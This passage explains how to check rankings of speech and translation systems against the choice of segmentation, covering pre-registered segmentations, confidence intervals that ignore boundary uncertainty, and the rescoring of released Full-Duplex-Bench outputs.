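An evaluator can check a comparison by keeping the systems' outputs fixed and recomputing the scores under several reasonable segmentations. For a voice assistant, the evaluator could vary whether utterances are joined across gaps of 0.5 or 1 second, whether an opening greeting is included, and whether speech counts anywhere in the clip or only after the user's turn. For translation, the evaluator could use two segmenters. The evaluator should choose the segmentations before seeing the scores and report the results for all of them, since trying many makes it easier to find one that favors a preferred system.

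If the same system scores best under all of those segmentations, the choice among them doesn't explain its lead. If the ranking changes, as it did for PersonaPlex, the evaluator has to decide which definition fits the intended use. A person who wants an assistant to wait until they finish should care more about speech after the turn than speech anywhere in the clip.

Ordinary error bars don't cover uncertainty about where the boundaries belong. Jung and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 7.4 to 22.2 percentage points for HiPLEX's lead over ordinary GRPO in natural pauses on Moshi. They calculated it by repeatedly resampling the clips without moving any boundaries, so it measures only how much the result depends on the choice of clips.

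Scores are easy to recompute when researchers release the recordings too. One such release, *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.0 model outputs*, contains 7,997 responses from 11 runs of the benchmark. Other researchers can rescore these responses under new rules, but testing a different warm-up or conversation history requires running the models again, because those changes affect the models' behavior.
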